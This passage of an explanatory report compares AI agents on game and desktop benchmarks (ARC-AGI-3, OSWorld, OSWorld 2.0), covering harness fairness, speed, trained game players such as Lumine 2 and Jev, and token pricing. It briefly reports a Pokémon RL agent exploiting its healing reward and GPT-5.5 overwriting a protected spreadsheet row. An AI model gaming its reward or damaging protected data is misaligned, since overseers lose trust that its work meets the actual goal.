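
- **Reasoning discarded:** The model works out the rules every turn and produces 100 × 5,300 = 530,000 output tokens, which cost $26.50.
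- **Reasoning kept:** The model works out the rules once and produces 5,000 + 100 × 300 = 35,000 output tokens, which cost $1.75. Sending the earlier reasoning again each turn adds about 2 million cached tokens, or $2. The total is about $3.75.

Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in context makes each request longer, but reading that reasoning at the cached rate is much cheaper than generating it again. The model also makes fewer wasted moves when its plan is still in context, and each move avoided saves a whole request.

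Measured savings were smaller than in this example. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed. ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses. The adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.66 times as fast.

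Good notes can replace some of the lost reasoning. Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes. In one short line, it recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at low effort. This may be because, with no private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. The difference could also be chance, since there was only one run at each setting.

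### Whether an adapted harness is a fair test

When ARC Prize launched the test, it excluded special harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure how well a model handles a new problem, without counting the ingenuity of the engineers who prepared it. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* supports this decision mainly with results from a harness that researchers had developed using three of the public games. In a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness therefore probably contains a strategy that suits only certain games.

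ARC Prize also values one simple harness for every company. If each company uses its own, a difference in scores could come from the model or from the software around it. Outsiders also can't see the retained reasoning to check what the model carried forward.

OpenAI argues that the standard harness puts its models at a disadvantage that customers rarely face, because it removes their reasoning after every action. Its models are trained to keep their reasoning during a task, and both ChatGPT and Codex work this way. OpenAI recommends retaining reasoning and using compaction when comparing models.

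In September, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result with separate labels, but some coverage still mixed them up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a smaller but still very large improvement over Sol.

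The Next Web's headline goes too far, however. The adapted harness is very different from one that engineers design around particular games, because it contains no maps, strategies or other information about the games. It lets the model keep conclusions it reached by itself, as the human testers could. ARC Prize's stated policy is to try to give people and AI systems the same procedure, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would also have struggled.

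ARC Prize separately tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers could not run code, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The adapted harness is therefore a fair test of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do as OpenAI sells it, but not a fair way to rank it against a model tested on the standard harness. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Astra by almost nine points on the standard harness, but comparing Fable's 79% there with Astra's 100% on the adapted harness would have put Astra well ahead.

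Even that lead may partly reflect how the two models write notes. A model that explains its thinking in its visible replies loses less of its reasoning on the standard harness than one that reasons mostly in private. ARC Prize would need to run each model several times with its reasoning retained to find out which is better at the games. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, five adapted runs of one model would cost about $94,000.

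## Tests of ordinary desktop work

OpenAI advertises Astra's computer control for office chores such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar. The best-known test of such work is OSWorld, which runs a real operating system with ordinary programs, including Chrome, an email client and the office suite LibreOffice. Like the game tests with fixed rules, it starts every model at the same point and scores the result automatically.

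### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system. Each task runs in a virtual machine, which the test software can reset after every attempt. Before the model takes over, a set-up program downloads files, opens applications and arranges windows, so the model usually begins partway through a job.

The model receives a written instruction and a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. It returns mouse and keyboard inputs until it marks the task as finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the first experiments. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because they ask for a feature that the program doesn't have, and a model passes them by marking them as impossible.

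A checking program then examines the state of the machine. To check that a model deleted Amazon's cookies, it reads the browser's cookie store. To check a spreadsheet edit, it compares the file with a correct version. Only the final state counts, so a model may use menus, keyboard shortcuts or typed commands.

One task asks the model to clean up a column of movie titles. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, a study of how fast models do desktop work, had GPT-6 Astra do it five times. The fastest method went like this:

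1. The harness sends Astra the instruction and a screenshot of the spreadsheet.
2. Astra selects the 28 cells from C2 to C29, types one formula and presses Alt+Enter to fill them all. In the formula, TRIM removes surplus spaces and PROPER capitalizes each word.
3. Astra saves the file.
4. The checking program examines the saved titles and awards full marks.

One run took two turns and 40 seconds. In another, Astra entered separate formulas for successive rows and went back to a paste menu, which took seven turns and 97 seconds. Both runs earned full marks, so the score does not reflect the difference in speed.

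### Scores from 2024 to 2026

For a human baseline, Xie and colleagues asked computer science students to do the tasks. The students had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. A model that beats this score is better than a capable newcomer, but not necessarily than someone who uses the program every day.

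| Date | Model or system | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision, screenshots only | Original | 5.8% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4, text description of the screen | Original | 12.2% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 28% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 in a harness called Agent S2 | Original | 41.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% |
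| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50 selected tasks | 91.6% each |

The best system that Xie and colleagues tested read the accessibility tree instead of looking at the screen. The tree is a text list of the buttons, menus and other items in each window, with their positions. Models that had only the screenshot often could not work out where to click.

By mid-2026, several companies had models that scored well above the students. Aggarwal and colleagues list four models, from Alibaba's Qwen team, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that scored 78.7% to 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. The students did the original tasks, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. The September scores also allow partial credit and cover only 50 tasks, which Aggarwal and colleagues chose because models rank almost exactly the same on them as on the larger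 set. But these differences in testing are far too small to explain a rise from 12% to above 90%.

Chance matters less here than in the long games. When Astra did the 50 tasks five times at low reasoning effort, it earned full marks on the same 42 every time and never on six others. It missed full marks once on each of the remaining two. The top three models have the same score, possibly because the last few tasks are unusually hard or their checking programs reject valid answers. Either way, the original test can no longer separate the best models by success alone.

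### Why the systems of 2025 were slow

In 2025, a system could succeed at a desktop task and still be too slow to be useful. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, report that one system took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they thought a person should finish in under 30 seconds.

One study timed two leading harnesses on 39 tasks. In one, GTA1, OpenAI's o3 proposed several possible actions at each step, and a second call to o3 picked the best. A small vision model then turned a plan such as "click the Open button" into coordinates. The calls to o3 took more than 90% of the time, while taking screenshots and carrying out the actions took about 1%, so a faster computer would have saved almost no time.

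Because the history grew with every step, late steps could take three times as long as early ones. If every step adds the same amount of history, the model has to process about four times as much material over a 100-step attempt as over a 50-step one.

Extra steps were therefore expensive, and a small error could cause dozens of them. In one task, GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. o3 correctly chose to open the list of search engines and scroll to Bing, but the vision model kept giving coordinates near the browser tabs. o3 detected that the list had not changed and tried again. This loop took 18 steps and 27 minutes, and cost $8.47. Nine other loops followed the same pattern, and GTA1 reached its limit of 100 steps after wasting 72 of them.

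To measure wasted steps, Abhyankar and colleagues worked out a short human route for each of the 369 tasks. They concluded that the leading systems took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This probably overstates the waste on successful tasks. The figures come from dividing the best system's success rate, 41.4%, by two efficiency scores, 15.6% and 9.6%, which also penalize steps spent on failed tasks. If failures used half the step limit on average, for example, the penalty alone would double the ratio. Successful tasks would then have taken about 1.3 times the minimum number of steps by the first measure, instead of 2.7.

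Models have since become much faster. At low effort, Astra averaged 90 seconds per task, less than the students' median of 112 seconds, although the two figures cover different sets of tasks. One reason for Astra's speed is that it plans and chooses coordinates itself, and it points accurately. OpenAI reports that it scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items in screenshots of professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

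Another reason is that Astra sends several inputs at once. Abhyankar and colleagues had suggested grouping actions this way after finding that the average spreadsheet task needed 13.2 actions but only 4.5 looks at the screen. Astra averaged 19 actions in 5.9 turns across all the tasks. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited it to one action per turn and used a higher effort setting, its score stayed the same but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

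However, making each step faster can make the whole task slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 268 seconds per task at medium reasoning effort but 492 at low, because with less reasoning it kept repeating actions that did not work. Its score was also lower at low effort, 33.6% compared with 57.6%. In another experiment, the harness returned each screenshot within milliseconds instead of the usual two to three seconds. Astra's average time rose from 90 to 99 seconds, partly because some screenshots arrived before the program had reacted. For example, after opening a "Save As" window, Astra received a screenshot without it and requested another. Hu's Pokémon harness avoided this problem by waiting until the picture stopped changing.

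### Longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes and involves one or two programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced these tasks with 108 that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the model has to file a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines and fills in an old-fashioned web portal, using receipts from an email account and charges from a bank website. It also has to find the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email can arrive while the model is working and change what it should claim. If the documents contradict each other, the model should ask the user, who is played by another AI model that knows only certain facts.

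The test reports two scores because a single pass or fail gives little information about performance on a task this long. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met in the final result, with about 27 checkpoints per task. The completion score counts only tasks where the model got everything right. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores in the June 2026 paper, earning 54.8% of the partial credit but completing only 20.6% of the tasks.

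A gap this large is unsurprising with so many checkpoints. A model with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would pass all of them only 44% of the time.

The models could usually click and type correctly, but they forgot conditions in the instructions, overlooked new messages and submitted work without checking it. Recovering from mistakes or repairing them made up less than 7% of their activity. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take over 163 minutes.

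Even among tasks that a person could finish within half an hour, only 11% were easy for the models. One booking site had a pop-up window that kept moving, so by the time the model clicked on the close button, the button was somewhere else. Slow models have the same problem in real-time games.

Newer models earn more partial credit and work faster. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access and estimated the times by simulating the models' response speed. Aggarwal and colleagues instead timed actual runs on 52 tasks.

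| Model | Tested by | Partial score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 65.7% | About 75 min (simulated) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | About 40 min (simulated) |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | Aggarwal and colleagues | 76.9% | 21 min |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Aggarwal and colleagues | 75.0% | 15 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort | Aggarwal and colleagues | 59.9% | 34 min |
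| Claude Opus 5, low effort | Aggarwal and colleagues | 52.1% | 23 min |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | Aggarwal and colleagues | 28.5% | 80 min |

The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because the tasks, harnesses and possibly the effort settings differed. For example, Opus 5 scores 70.2% in OpenAI's table, compared with 52.1% at low effort. But Astra is ahead in both sets, and in both it finishes well before a person would.

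Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, so it is comparable to Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% rather than its 20.6% completion rate. Even the partial scores are not fully comparable, because the one for Opus 4.8 covers all 108 tasks. Astra still misses about a quarter of the available credit, so it probably makes at least one mistake on many tasks. Neither set of results includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the best current score is probably higher.

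### Whether computer use is "solved"

After the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the education consultant Leon Furze (2026) wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that computer use had "for the most part, been solved". Furze had tried early versions of the technology in 2024 and 2025 and now regularly uses Claude in a browser to manage a website and update course materials.

The claim is nearly true for short tasks in familiar programs. Astra gets about nine in ten right, takes about as long as a person, and usually gets the same ones right when it repeats them. The OSWorld 2.0 results do not support the claim for jobs of an hour or more. An expense report needs every field to be correct, so someone still has to find the errors in one that is three-quarters right.

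Vision is another weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

That percentage is a share of the mistakes, and the top five models made few, answering 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. The 85.8% figure matters more for desktop work because Astra looks at the screen about 50 times in an average OSWorld 2.0 task. But a model can often notice a bad click in the next screenshot and correct it, which it can't do with a wrong answer in an exam.

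Other tests from late 2026 also found visual weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent problems across 2,876 questions that are easy for people, from reading text to following moving objects. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested models on 387 tasks with and without a harness that let them work in several steps. The harness reduced several kinds of visual error by about a fifth, including misidentified objects and misjudged sizes. But cases where models mistook things that overlap in a flat picture for things that line up in depth only fell from 102 to 101. That error would rarely matter in a spreadsheet, though it could ruin a shot in Portal.

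The Remote Labor Index sets a higher standard. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

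This is very fast progress, but the index measures whole projects, not just screen control. A model can make every click correctly and still fail because its design is poor or it misunderstood the client. It can also succeed by writing code and hardly using a screen. The 41.3% is therefore evidence against the claim that AI can take over most freelance work, but Furze's claim was much narrower.

### Whether games predict desktop results

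Games and desktop work both require a model to find things on a screen, keep accurate notes over hundreds of turns and notice when an action had no effect. GTA1 clicked repeatedly near the browser tabs, much as Claude kept walking into the same wall in Pokémon. Forgetting an expense rule is a similar mistake to Kimi K3 forgetting a parcel.

Kimi K3's desktop results depend heavily on the length of the task. On the 50 short OSWorld tasks, K3 at maximum effort scored 89.6%, the same as Astra at high effort, but took more than four times as long. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, K3 scored 28.5% and Astra 75.0% at the same settings. K3 also reached only the middle of the first forest in Hu's Pokémon run. A long game may therefore reveal a weakness that short desktop tasks miss, but one run of one game is weak evidence for this.

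Scores on puzzle games are no better a guide to desktop work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness as on OpenAI's version of OSWorld 2.0, but three models would rank the same way by chance one time in six. Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 30 points on the games but by only 2.4 points on the desktop test.

Desktop jobs also require skills that games rarely test, such as knowing accounting rules, reconciling conflicting documents and deciding when to ask the user. A model that gets lost in a game's caves may still do well at office work, where it can usually open a file by name.

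The biggest difference is that many desktop programs can also be controlled through text. A model can rename a thousand files with one typed command or change a spreadsheet with a short program, without using the screen. OSWorld 2.0 mainly tests work on the screen, yet 78% of GPT-5.5's effort there went to code, files and direct connections to programs. For Claude Opus 4.7, about 37% went to these methods and 37% to the visible interface. Furze's main assistant is Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on a computer with no monitor attached.

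These methods are like reading a game's memory, which screen-only harnesses forbid. They are often faster, but the model can miss things the screen would have shown. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 added purchases to a workbook by editing the file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the workbook intact, but it missed one of the approvals.

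A model still needs the screen when a program has no text interface, as with some old company portals, or when the result is visual, such as a slide or an edited video. Someone choosing a model for such work should check how its score was achieved. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that combines clicks with typed commands on OSWorld 2.0, so its results measure both. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a newer test, WeaveBench, in which a judge examines the screenshots and the record of actions as well as the finished files. That record shows whether a model used the program on the screen or bypassed it.

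## Small models trained or built to play games

General models play games slowly and at high cost because each turn requires a request to a very large model. A developer can avoid most of this cost by doing more work before play begins, either training a small model to play or writing software that leaves the model only simple choices. Each turn then costs almost nothing, but the preparation can be expensive and may be useful for only one game.

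### Trial and error on Pokémon Red

*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play the game with about 2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It wasn't trained on text, so it can't follow the dialogue or recall a walkthrough. Each turn, it receives the last three frames in half-size greyscale and a small map of the tiles it has visited. It also receives each Pokémon's health and level, and which story events are complete, from the game's data. It then presses one of seven buttons.

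Reinforcement learning favours the presses that raise the score, so the researchers had to decide what earns points:

| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Completes an event, such as a trainer battle or a step in a quest | 2 |
| Reaches a tile for the first time in that attempt | 0.005 |
| Restores a Pokémon's health | 2.5 × the share of full health restored |
| Gains levels | 0.5 per level until the team's levels add up to 22, then 0.125 |

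An emulator can quickly supply the enormous amount of play that training needs. One copy of the game handled about 392 random presses per second on an ordinary processor. A real Game Boy would allow about 2.5 per second at the same button timing, so the emulator gets through an hour of play in roughly 23 seconds, not counting the time spent on learning. The researchers ran 32 copies at once.

Changes to the points had large effects. Without the points for new tiles, the agent reached no milestones. When those points were ten times as high, it explored almost constantly, avoided battles and menus to save steps, and rarely beat the first gym leader. Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur found a way to exploit the points for healing and never got through Mt. Moon to Cerulean City. Restoring half of one Pokémon's health earned 1.25 points, as much as visiting 250 new tiles.

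The standard agent beat the first gym leader and reached Mt. Moon in 97% of attempts, but beat the second gym leader in only 27%. These figures are averages over five separately trained copies of the agent, each tested 30 times, so they are much better evidence of reliability than the single runs on the public streams. But the task covered only about a fifth of the game, and it began after the parcel errand because the first part of the story requires the player to turn back.

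Memory was a weakness here too. One quest requires three actions in the right order without leaving a house. Of the agents that played with fast text and no battle animations, 71% visited the house but only 19% finished the quest. With a form of memory added to the network, 49% of agents reached the city and 48% finished the quest.

The agent would need new points, new game-state data and new training for each additional game. Smaller experiments can be very cheap. *Developer trains a small AI on a single RTX 3080 Ti* (Downing, 2026) describes a model that used one gaming graphics card to learn what Pokémon Red's buttons do by predicting what would happen next, though this is far less than it would need to learn to finish the game.

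### Learning from recorded play

Training a model on recordings of people playing avoids the need to design a points system for every game. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games to train a model to copy players' inputs, a method called behaviour cloning. After further training on games it had not seen, the model had a success rate on tasks in those games up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch. A rise from 25% to 38% would be an improvement of that size. Experience from other games therefore reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the work needed for a new one.

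Lumine 2, released in the first days of December 2026, is the most successful player of this kind so far. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes it as the first agent, to the team's knowledge, to complete the main stories of modern big-budget games. According to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the team started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open Alibaba model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, using 256 Nvidia H100 processors.

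| Game | In the training data | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk 2077 | Yes | Main story finished | 23.7 hours |
| Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 | No | Main story finished | Not given |
| Marvel's Spider-Man 2 | Yes | Main story finished | About 23 hours |
| Genshin Impact | Yes | First region's story finished | 14.3 hours |
| World of Warcraft | Yes | Character at level 31 | 21 hours |
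| Honkai: Star Rail | No | Hours of progress | Not given |
| Phantom Blade Zero | No | Hours of progress | Not given |

Faisal compares the Cyberpunk run with the average player's 27.3 hours on HowLongToBeat, a site that collects completion times. By that measure, Lumine 2 plays at roughly human speed, which none of the general models in the Pokémon streams did. The comparison doesn't establish that Lumine 2 is the better player, because people stop to look around and an agent trained on the game may have learned where to go in training.

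The team tested 35 games, of which 14 were absent from training. The best result on unseen material is Phantom Liberty, because Lumine 2 finished a story it could not have memorized from its recordings. But the expansion has the same controls, menus and combat as Cyberpunk 2077, which was in the training data, and much of the same city. Honkai: Star Rail also resembles a game in the training data, Genshin Impact, which is made by the same company, miHoYo. Lumine 2 made hours of progress in the entirely new games without instructions or extra training, but Zou does not list any of them among the completed stories.

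### How Lumine 2 plays in real time

The game never pauses for Lumine 2. It goes through the whole control cycle five times a second:

1. The software captures a screenshot 720 pixels high.
2. The model receives it together with the frames from the last 24 seconds, about 120 pictures at that rate.
3. The model also receives its own earlier reasoning from the last several minutes.
4. It returns a keyboard or mouse action, and the next cycle begins 200 milliseconds after the last one.

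Over 23.7 hours, that makes about 427,000 opportunities to act. The same number of Astra calls would have cost around $73,000 at their average list price in Portal, and Astra would have been far too slow to make them in real time.

A growing history would soon slow Lumine 2 down as well, so it uses a method called Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid, which keeps recent frames and a longer record in one context window. Judging by the name, the oldest frames probably drop out as new ones arrive, while the longer record grows for a while and is then cut back. The model therefore never has to process much more than a few minutes of play, however long the session lasts.

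Lumine 2 fits on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, which runs the game at the same time. It uses 14.1 gigabytes of the card's memory. The first version, described in *Lumine* (2025), was trained on 2,400 hours of recorded play with 64 H100 processors. It needed several processors to play and still had delays. Lumine 2 came about a year later and used roughly four times as much recorded play and four times as many processors for training, but it needs much less hardware to run.

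A memory of several minutes seems far too short for a 24-hour story. Many modern games compensate by showing the current goal on screen. Cyberpunk 2077, for instance, marks the destination and draws a route to it on a small map. Pokémon Red does neither, so a player who forgets the goal has to work it out again. Zou reports that controlling the character is no longer the main problem, and that the recurring failures come from memory and from learning during play. Models of very different sizes therefore have the same weakness in long games.

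Results also vary between games. Kaneko's *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる* (2026) describes the agent as rather clumsy at times. Faisal notes that the published material gives completion times but no success rates or numbers of retries. Without those, the 23.7 hours could be a typical run or the best of many. The model's weights are free to download, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can run it repeatedly to check. Repeating the training would be harder because the team released 8,788 hours of its recordings, somewhat less than the model was trained on.

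Letting a small model control a whole computer is also risky. Lumine 2 sends ordinary keyboard and mouse input through the operating system, and according to its documentation, this input is not confined to the game. If another window comes to the front, the model could start clicking and typing in it. It is safer to run the model on a machine with no logged-in accounts or important files.

### Why a distant model fails in an action game

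Running the model locally also removes the network delay. This matters in games like Xenon 2, a 1989 shooter in which the player steers a spaceship through a scrolling level while enemies approach and fire. If the harness can't pause the game, each answer from a remote model is late by the round trip to the server plus the model's processing time.

Suppose a bullet takes two seconds to cross the screen:

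| Player | Time from screenshot to input | How far the bullet moves |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the same computer | 0.2 seconds | A tenth of the screen |
| The same model on a server, with 0.2 seconds of network delay | 0.4 seconds | A fifth of the screen |
| GPT-6.1 Sol at its median speed in the browser-game tests | 6.1 seconds | Across the whole screen three times over |

With a steady delay of 0.4 seconds, the second player could learn to aim and dodge slightly ahead of what it sees. But network delay often varies, and if one answer takes 0.3 seconds and the next a second, the same input may move the ship out of danger the first time and into a bullet the next.

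Sending more screenshots doesn't solve this. The harness could send five a second without waiting for each answer and get five inputs a second, but each input would still be based on an old screenshot. A more intelligent model might plan further ahead and need fewer quick reactions, but it usually takes longer to answer. Most of Sol's 6.1 seconds probably came from the model's own processing, so a better connection would help large models very little and matters most for models that are already fast.

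Zhao and colleagues had models write short programs. Such programs would avoid the delay, but only if the model can describe the right reactions in code, which is easier for a simple shooter than for a fight in a crowded 3D city.

### Jev and its lists of choices

Jev made each turn cheap because it is a decision model, which chooses from a list of options and gives each one a probability. In September 2026, Christian Mathiesen of the software company Frigade used Jev to finish Pokémon Red in 16,150 decisions. The run took 37 hours and 40 minutes and cost $1.65, or about a hundredth of a cent per decision.

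Other parts of the system did most of the work that had defeated general models:

- Ordinary code read the game's memory, so Jev never had to interpret the screen.
- A prepared guide told the system where to go next.
- A path-finding algorithm worked out the route.
- Claude Opus 5 helped when the run reached a dead end.

An invented example shows which decisions Jev had to make. Suppose the guide's next goal is the shop in Viridian City. The code reads the character's position and the team's health, then offers three choices: walk to the shop, heal first, or fight in the grass to gain a level. Jev chooses the shop, and the path-finding algorithm turns that choice into dozens of button presses. A general model with only screenshots would have to recognize the shop, remember the goal and find its way around fences. The average of 8.4 seconds per decision is not as slow as it sounds, because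 carrying out one choice can take that long.

When Jev had to choose single buttons instead, it failed to leave the first town, which shows that it could not play the game without the prepared choices. This doesn't show how much Jev contributed once it had them. Testing a program that picked from the same lists at random would help measure that. If the program also finished the game, only more slowly, Jev's success would be almost entirely due to the lists. PokeBotBad showed that a good enough script doesn't need an AI model.

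Mathiesen states in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, the page for the stream, that Jev knew where to go only because it had a guide, then uses the point to advertise Frigade's product, an assistant that guides people through software. The source code is public, so readers can check how the work was divided.

The headline of *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) misleadingly contrasts Jev's run of under a week with chatbots that stalled for months. Those chatbots had to find their way with much less help, and several general models had finished Red or Blue by then. Jev also needed one of them to get past its dead ends.

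The $1.65 probably doesn't include that help. Claude Fable 5 cost about 3.7 cents per turn in Hu's FireRed run, and at that rate $1.65 would pay for only 45 turns. It also can't include the time Mathiesen spent on the guide and the code.

### When preparation pays for itself

Preparation is worth more to someone who needs thousands of runs than to a hobbyist who wants a game finished once. A game studio, for example, has to check after every update that players can still complete old quests. miHoYo is developing a model called Gamer, whose intended uses include checking quests and repeating tests after changes to a game (松本, 2026, *miHoYo、ゲームを遊ぶAIの研究成果を公開*). Sada (2026), in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games*, reports that the model uses a mouse and keyboard as a person would, and that the company's Honkai AI team is working on it with researchers from the National University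 of Singapore and Tsinghua University.

松本 adds that the researchers tried Gamer on two side quests and seven minigames from Honkai: Star Rail and in a game environment based on Doom. This is much less than finishing a story, but an AI player that reliably completes the same side quest after every update would already be useful to a studio.

Whether a trained player saves money depends on how often someone uses it:

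Break-even number of runs = extra preparation cost ÷ (general model's cost per run − trained player's cost per run)

The formula applies only if the trained player is cheaper per run. For a player like Lumine 2, a rough estimate of the preparation cost needs a few assumptions:

- **Training:** 256 processors for two weeks at $2.50 per processor-hour cost about $215,000.
- **Recordings:** 10,000 hours of play at $15 an hour cost $150,000.
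- **Electricity during play:** A PC that draws 0.8 kilowatts, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs 16 cents an hour, or about $4 for the Cyberpunk run.

Preparation cost an estimated $365,000, excluding the researchers' salaries and failed experiments. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because the length of the training is a guess.

For a general model, the price depends heavily on the task. Astra's Portal run cost $571 at list prices. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes Buddy, an agent that completed the main quests of the game Dogwood for a median of $0.69. Buddy used small general models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and played for at least 45 minutes, and its only instruction was to win. The test skipped the fights to save time, so a complete run would cost more.

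The last row of the table is based on Hu's estimate that Fable 5 finished about a tenth of FireRed for $73.50. At that rate, the whole game would cost $735 if the model never got stuck. The row is also based on an assumed cost of $5,000 for an engineer to build a system like Jev's.

| Choice | Preparation | General model, per run | Trained or built player, per run | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
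| Train a player like Lumine 2 instead of using Astra for day-long runs | $365,000 | $571 | $4 | About 640 runs |
| Train the same player instead of using Buddy for 45-minute runs | $365,000 | $0.69 | $0.12 | About 640,000 runs |
| Download Lumine 2 and buy a $2,000 graphics card instead of using Astra | $2,000 | $571 | $4 | 4 runs |
| Build a system like Jev's instead of using Fable 5 | $5,000 | $735 | $1.65 | 7 runs |

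The first two rows have the same preparation cost but differ by a factor of a thousand. When a small general model can do the job for under a dollar, hardly anyone would save money by training a new player. The figure in the third row is low because someone else paid for the training and gave the result away. A company that sells access to a general model has to recover its training costs through token prices, so part of Astra's $571 also pays for preparation.

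Jev's break-even point is low partly because of its harness. Astra could choose from the same lists, and if each decision took 500 tokens of new input and 5 of output, 16,150 decisions would cost about $85 at its standard rates. Most of the $733 saved per run would then come from the guide, the memory reading and the path-finding. Replacing Astra with Jev would save a further $83 per run, so Jev is worthwhile mainly for someone who plans many runs.

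All these comparisons assume that every run succeeds. If a player finishes only some of its runs, the cost per finished game is the cost per run divided by the success rate. A $4 run that works one time in five costs $20 per finished game, still far below $571. A cheap player can therefore fail often and still cost less per finished game than an expensive one, as long as it sometimes succeeds and a program or person can tell when it has.

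An update that moves a building could break Jev's guide, and a new game would need a new guide and new code to read that game's memory. Lumine 2 can start an unfamiliar game without further preparation. General models adapt even more easily, because a tester can change their goal with one sentence. In Dogwood, Buddy beat the Goblin King by force when told to pursue heroic conquest, and reached an ending through diplomacy when told to avoid unnecessary conflict. A studio that wants to test both endings may prefer to pay more per run for that flexibility.

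Cost may not determine which kind of player to use in an action game that can't be paused, because only a fast local player or a program written in advance can react in time.

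## How the price of a run is calculated

The prices quoted so far, such as $73.50 for 2,000 turns of FireRed, come from multiplying token counts by published rates. Anyone with the token counts from a run's log can check these prices or calculate what the same tokens would cost with another model.

### The formula

OpenAI describes the calculation as applying the right rate to each category of tokens and adding up the results. For a whole run, that means:

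Cost = sum over all turns of (new input × input rate + cache writes × write rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate)

- **New input** is text or images that the provider processes once and doesn't store.
- **Cache writes** are input that the provider processes and also stores for later turns, usually at 1.25 times the input rate.
- **Cached input** is stored material that a later request sends again unchanged. It usually costs a tenth of the input rate, and less on some newer models.
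- **Output** is everything the model generates, including reasoning that the customer never sees.

Each input token falls into only one of the first three categories, so the write rate replaces the input rate instead of adding to it.

A model has to compute intermediate results for every token it reads. Caching saves money because the provider can keep these results and reuse them if the next request starts with exactly the same tokens. According to OpenAI's caching guide, sending the same text ten times with caching costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of sending it once, compared with ten times without caching. But a change near the start of a request prevents reuse of everything after it. Hu once left the tool definitions out of the requests for summaries. Because the definitions come first, the provider had to process the whole history again. Hu says this mistake costs 24% of a run.

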